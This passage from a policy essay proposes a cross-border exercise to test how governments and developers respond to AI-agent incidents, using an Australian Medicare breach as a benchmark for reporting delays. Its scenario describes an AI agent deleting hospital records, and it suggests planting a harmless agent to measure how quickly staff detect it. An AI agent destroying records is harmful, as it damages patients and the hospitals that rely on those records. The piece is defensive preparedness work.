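The Medicare breach is another reason for caution. Australia already had a cybersecurity coordinator, an AI safety institute and an inbox for reporting weaknesses, but the coordinator and the institute did not hear about the message in the inbox for nine days. A regional fund should probably still place its team in an existing cybersecurity centre, because that saves money and the staff there already know their counterparts. However, the fund's members should not assume the centre is ready until it has passed a test.

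### A joint exercise

The World Internet Conference's report identifies cross-border exercises as one of the clearest gaps in governments' preparations. A regional fund could run one as follows:

1. Each participant files a short plan beforehand, as Mengesha suggests, so that the organisers can compare its promises with its actions.
2. Late on a Saturday, the organisers send a message to a public inbox in one member state. It reports that an AI agent may be deleting hospital records.
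3. A hospital in a second member state reports similar damage. The developer says that the agent is not its own, and the organisers hold back the logs for six hours.
4. A minister publicly blames the wrong company. At the same time, a global body asks for information that the regional team has already collected.
5. The developer finds the agent and stops it. The regional team moves a small test payment, and the two hospitals restore practice copies of their records.
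6. Within a month, the participants publish their results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The targets in this table are suggestions. The Medicare case gives an idea of how far some governments and developers may be from meeting them.

| Measure of readiness | Target | Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a developer to report an incident it knows about | 24 hours | At least 29 days |
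| Time for an official to read the notice | 15 minutes | Almost 36 hours |
| Time for the notice to reach the national cybersecurity coordinator | 2 hours | 9 days |
| Time for a developer to say whether an agent is its own | 6 hours | Not tested, since OpenAI already knew |
| Time for a test payment to arrive | 1 day | Not tested |
| Public statements that participants later have to correct | None | Not confirmed |

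The fund should publish the slowest result for each measure as well as the average. If nine members read the notice in 10 minutes and the tenth takes 36 hours, the average is almost four hours, which hides both the good results and the failure. The fund should help the slowest member fix the problem and retest that member within three months.

Developers need to take part because the members cannot test the first and fourth measures without them. If a company refuses, its government customers should know before they renew its contract.

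The exercise should also test whether anyone notices an agent when no message arrives. With an agency's permission, the organisers could run a harmless agent on one of its less important systems and count the days until the staff report it.
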